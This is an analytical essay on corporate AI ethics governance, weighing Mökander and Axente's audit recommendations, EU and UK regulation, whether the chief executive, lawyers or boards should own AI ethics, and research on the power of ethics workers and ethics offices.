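Mökander and Axente make eight recommendations to policymakers and regulators:

1. Support standard measures and reporting formats.
2. Provide working definitions of automated decision-making systems.
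3. Give guidance on resolving conflicts between values.
4. Help organisations share what they learn.
5. Create an independent body to oversee audits.
6. Give companies incentives to adopt audits voluntarily.
7. Promote trust through transparency and accountability.
8. Provide leadership from government.

The independent body is the most important of these, and the one an audit firm has the least commercial reason to propose. It could inspect the auditors' work and compare companies, which a client's own auditor can't do. Standard formats would help, because outsiders can't easily compare reports that measure different things. But a company could still decline to cooperate unless the body could demand evidence.

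Since 2021 the European Union has made part of this field compulsory. When Mökander and Axente wrote, its AI Act was still a proposal, which encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk class. Article 95 of the final 2024 Act keeps this approach. Companies may apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to those other systems, but they don't have to hire an auditor to check.

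The EU AI Act lists software that judges individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so its binding rules would eventually cover the invented lender if it operated in the EU. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for other high-risk systems to August 2028. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time, though Raposo's complaint is that the Act demands too much. A voluntary audit could help a lender prepare in the meantime, but it wouldn't prove that the lender complied with the law.

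Britain has relied more on building an assurance industry, and speakers at techUK's summit in December 2025 disagreed about whether regulation should come first. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, argued that it should, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital Ethics Summit 2025*. She said regulation has to define "what good looks like", because otherwise people choose their own standards and nobody can compare the results. Liam Booth of the AI company Anthropic warned the UK not to "rush toward regulation" before people understood the technology. He also thought an assurance market needs more companies using AI to thrive.

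Marcus's objection is fundamental because, in ethics-based auditing, a company may choose the principles that the auditor applies. A lender that allows a 20-point gap could pass its audit while a competitor with a stricter limit fails. Mökander and Axente can reply that they meant audits to supplement the law. But where the law requires little, a voluntary audit has to do more than they intended.

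The British government has since backed an AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. Its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics for assurance practitioners and a framework for their skills, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK leads the industry advisory group. The consortium's work partly answers the call for shared standards, but it does not yet amount to oversight of audits. Certifying audit processes and accrediting firms are longer-term goals, according to Bourne and Leader of the law firm Burges Salmon. For now, British companies have no official accreditation to help them judge how careful an auditor is.

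## Who inside a company should be responsible

An auditor can find that a lender has broken its own fairness rule, but someone in the company then has to change the software, the staff bonus or the rule. Axente's third proposal is that the chief executive should own such questions. She put it most plainly in October 2024, at a briefing that Board Agenda, a corporate governance magazine, held with Diligent, which sells governance software. She said that "no one lower than the CEO" should own the ethical issues that come with AI.

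### The case for the chief executive

Axente's main reason was that people in other corporate roles don't have the power to make the key decisions that AI forces on a company. Her example was an HR department where several people had each received permission to create a chatbot. Employees with a problem might end up talking to several bots and never to a person. She thought the real question was "How do we work together as employees?", which she didn't consider a matter for Legal or Risk.

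Suppose one bot answers questions about holidays, another deals with sick pay and a third takes complaints. A lawyer could check each bot against employment and data protection law and approve them all. But nobody would have approved the combined result, which is that an employee with a bullying manager has to explain the problem to software.

The example only partly supports Axente's case for making the chief executive responsible, because a competent head of HR could count the bots and keep a person on the phone. The chief executive has to step in if the head of HR has a target for cutting staff, or if IT support and payroll are doing the same thing. Axente's argument is therefore strongest for questions that cross departments, or where a manager's targets conflict with the interests of the people the manager is supposed to serve.

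She also worried that legal teams "can very easily go down the compliance route". A company's lawyers usually have to find out whether a plan is legal. If it is, the discussion tends to stop before anyone asks whether the company should go ahead.

Still, the chief executive is an awkward choice, because the same person answers for revenue and launch dates and so has more reason than most to decide that an ethical problem can wait. The head of a large company also cannot review every system. AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems when the auditors arrived, so its chief executive could hardly have ruled on each one. Ownership has to be narrower, such as setting limits, deciding the hard cases that staff escalate and answering for the results.

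### Lawyers, risk owners and board committees

Axente was replying to Dale Waterman, a legal and compliance expert at Diligent who had worked at Microsoft. Waterman expected general counsels, the heads of companies' in-house legal teams, to play a greater part in managing AI because new laws were coming into force. Waterman also thought they could help with ethical decisions by guiding the chief executive, "if they have a good relationship".

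Axente and Waterman were closer than the exchange suggests, since she objected to making general counsels solely responsible and Waterman was describing an adviser. The condition about a good relationship supports Axente, because advice achieves little if the chief executive doesn't want to hear it. But she passed over an advantage that lawyers have, which is that an employer can't waive their professional duties, whereas a head of AI ethics usually has only the duties in a job description.

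John Davies, governance director at the consultancy Beyond Governance, thought boards could handle AI with their existing structures and that "the last thing you want is a new committee". He suggested extending the terms of reference of the audit and risk committees to cover AI. Caroline Cartellieri, a non-executive director, wanted boards to set fairly broad guardrails, because nobody can anticipate everything that might happen. Both suggestions are compatible with Axente's, because a board doesn't run the company. If the chief executive is responsible for the ethical questions, someone has to hold that person to account, and the board can question and, if necessary, replace them.

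Axente's own advice in 2021 was closer to Davies's. She told the Data Democratization Podcast that companies should assign an owner to AI risk and that the choice depends on the business. A bank, for example, will already have a chief risk officer. She also wanted companies to prepare their existing ethics committees for AI and to make sure that directors knew enough to decide well.

The advice from 2021 and 2024 needn't conflict, because a risk owner and a chief executive can have different jobs. But Axente also says that the vast majority of AI risks are ethical, which makes those jobs hard to separate. If the chief risk officer owns AI risk and the chief executive owns AI ethics, they are responsible for nearly the same thing, and each can assume the other is dealing with it.

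A workable division would go by type of decision:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What does the law require? | General counsel |
| Does this system stay within the company's limits? | Risk owner, with the ethics committee |
| What should the limits be, and what happens when no rule fits? | Chief executive |
| Is the chief executive doing this properly? | Board, through its audit or risk committee |

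Axente doesn't set out such a scheme, but it is compatible with what she said on both occasions. The one real disagreement left is over who sees a proposal first. The HR chatbots would have arrived as routine software requests, not marked as an ethical issue. If lawyers sort the requests, they may pass on only the cases that look legally doubtful, and the chief executive will never hear about the rest. Whoever does the sorting therefore needs instructions to look for more than legal problems.

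### What executives stand to gain

Chief executives also need a reason to take this on, and Axente suggested a mix of carrots and sticks. The sticks are regulation, public policy that signals where regulation is heading, and customers who may come to demand better. The carrots include motivated employees and products that do some good. She would alternate the two, using sticks when a company needs to move fast and carrots when it wants people to stay committed.

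Axente had seen how companies can react to penalties alone. When the GDPR arrived, some paused their data projects because they didn't know how to comply. She thought the harm done by social media was a more powerful argument than any law, because almost everyone had heard of it. She also hoped companies would judge AI by its effects on people and the planet as well as on profit. She was speaking during the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, when such goals were popular, and this part of her case depends on companies continuing to care about them.

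Ebert asked whether responsible AI could be a competitive advantage. Axente said it could, but only for a while, because she wanted it to become normal practice, with companies competing on other things. As more companies behave responsibly, each newcomer gains less by joining them, and the most reluctant companies gain almost nothing. The prospect of a competitive advantage might persuade the early adopters, but it would probably take penalties to move the last ones, so her business case relies more on regulators than it first appears to.

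Axente brought these ideas to the AI C-Suite Toolkit, guidance for top executives that she worked on with the World Economic Forum, which released it in January 2022. Ethics was going to have its own chapter, which Axente's group hoped would be the main one. But the group worried that the word might intimidate readers, so it combined ethics with risk and governance in a chapter on responsible AI. According to Axente, the chapter tells executives to acknowledge what the change will cost and to manage it as a change to the whole organisation. She said a company that just gives "free rein" to a few pioneers won't get far. She pointed to Microsoft and IBM as companies that had taken the systematic approach, but conceded that technology companies are imperfect models for others.

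The toolkit consists mostly of questions about strategy, organisation, risk and ethics. Sarkar and Evgeniou (2022), in *Artificial intelligence*, defend this format by arguing that asking the right questions can matter as much as finding answers. They warn executives that a seemingly successful AI project may prove costly later if it discriminates or infringes privacy. Their advice is for a company's top executives as a group, so a management team could work through the questions together without making any one person responsible.

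An earlier guide for directors, the World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership*, makes boards responsible for ensuring that management's AI plans fit the company's ethical standards. Together, the two guides support having executives make the decisions about AI and directors check them.

The Forum has been less willing than Axente to treat the advantage as temporary. The World Economic Forum's *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022) quotes the toolkit listing ethical AI among the things that distinguish "market leaders". More than three years later, the Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025) still made the competitive case, with Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, telling chief executives they could "convert trust into competitive advantage".

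The article promoted a playbook that the Forum had written with Accenture, a consulting firm. In *9 Guidelines on Advancing Transformative Responsible AI*, a report on the playbook, Alleyne (2025) says that under 1% of organisations have implemented responsible AI comprehensively. On Axente's account, almost any company that wants the advantage should therefore still be able to gain it. The low uptake suggests that the advantage is small or slow to arrive, or that executives don't believe in it.

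### Data scientists and doctors

Employees lower in the company can also take responsibility. Axente compares data scientists to doctors because the data they handle describes people's lives, so a mistake may affect someone for decades. She thinks people who work with personal data should take similar care.

The support system she wants for data scientists would be hard to copy from medicine. A doctor who refuses an unsafe instruction can cite a code that a regulator enforces, and the hospital can't replace the doctor with someone unlicensed. A data scientist who refuses can usually cite only the employer's policy, and the employer can give the work to someone else. Doctors also tend to meet their patients, while the designer of a hiring tool may never meet a rejected applicant.

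Axente's hopes for culture depend on people wanting to do the right thing. She told the podcast that responsible AI is a matter of "pull" as well as "push", and that companies should use the motivation their staff already have. In a later interview with Mark Matthews of the Champions Speakers Agency, published in European Business Magazine, she said companies should begin by making responsibility visible. She also wants employees to be free not to use AI. Senior management needs to protect that freedom, because if a manager bases targets on what colleagues produce with AI, an employee who declines to use it will soon look slow.

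### What happened to ethics workers

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when motivated people lack such protection. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They call the workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little formal authority and had to win support by persuasion.

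Product teams were mostly friendly, and one ethics worker, whom the researchers call Kate, heard "I'm happy to help you" from everyone. Problems arose when ethics advice put a launch at risk. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" if the team was holding up a product.

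Performance measures made this worse. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw any. The company also reorganised so often that he had three bosses in three months, and each reorganisation could break up the relationships ethics workers depended on. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Axente's group had reasoned in much the same way about executives.

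The study's best evidence for Axente's view is advice given to a worker called Dave. He was told that if he could ever get the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as one of the company's "North Star" metrics, the main numbers it used to judge itself, that "would have just changed everything". This was a prediction, and Dave hadn't seen it happen. Pursuing a metric could also waste time, as Ali and colleagues found ethics workers trying to measure things that may not be measurable when they could have been putting useful practices in place.

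Dave left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that if something went wrong around a launch, he would be the one to find it and might have to blow the whistle without protection. Other participants said that people from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face such pressure and often felt more obliged to speak up. The researchers recommend institutional support and whistleblower protection, and warn against relying on individuals to drive change.

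A few participants described a better process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee had to approve any use the assessment identified as sensitive. Most participants who had worked under such rules liked them. This supports Axente's preference for impact assessments, provided that someone can act on the findings.

The sample is small and possibly skewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Frustrated workers may have been more willing to talk, but the most frightened may have kept quiet. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at work, which is consistent with the interviews. The study appeared in June 2023, before most of the generative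 AI boom, so conditions at technology companies may have changed since.

### Does the ethics office have power?

Many companies put an ethics office or committee between the chief executive and the engineers. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade propose judging such an office by its power, which they define as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. They borrow three conditions from organisation theory. The office has to help the company cope with uncertainty, its expertise has to be hard to replace, and it has to be central. Being central means that its work connects with other departments' work and that its absence would quickly affect the company.

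An office that fails this test is symbolic, however sincere its members. Google's 2019 council would have failed because its members were unpaid outsiders whose advice the company could ignore. A committee that has to approve each HR chatbot before launch would have a good chance of passing. Biddle and his co-authors suggest asking whether the office can refuse a project and whether it has ever done so. The record of refusals is probably more informative, because a company can easily grant a veto it never expects anyone to use.

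They see three kinds of pressure that could give an office power: demands from the public or the market, government rules, and demands from people the company can't easily ignore, such as top managers, large investors or workers who are hard to replace. A chief executive who follows Axente's advice applies the third kind. It can work quickly, but it may end after a bad quarter or when a new chief executive takes over. While the support lasts, it would be wise to make the office's approval part of the normal release process, so that people would at least notice if it were removed.

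Biddle and his co-authors recognise that power doesn't guarantee good conduct. They describe an office that enforces its principles except when a deadline is close, and another that protects research subjects while helping to cover up misconduct elsewhere. This is a serious problem for making the chief executive responsible for AI ethics, because an ethics office that reports only to the chief executive may have power over everyone except the chief executive.

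A direct line to the board would help. In World Economic Forum's *5 ways companies can adopt ethical AI* (2020), one of the first chief AI ethics officers describes holding a post that an AI start-up created in 2014. The officer could take concerns to the board, organised a panel of advisers and worked with product teams from the beginning of a project. World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) recommends that companies appoint AI governance leaders and give them incentives, which would address the problem that Dave and James had with metrics.

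*Three key actions for COOs in the AI era*, from the business school IMD, reports that organisations hesitate to let a largely external advisory board block their decisions, and that considerably more of them have set up internal ethics committees, as Microsoft has. It adds that a committee's decisions can cause tension when they conflict with business priorities. Judged by how much power the committee has, some tension of this kind is a good sign, because a committee that never gets in the way of the business probably isn't changing much.

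None of this evidence compares companies whose chief executives take responsibility for ethical questions with companies that leave them to lawyers or committees. That comparison would be hard to make from public information because few large companies explain their internal AI governance. Ali and colleagues make a good case that ethics workers need backing from the top, but a determined board or a strict regulator might provide it as effectively as a chief executive.
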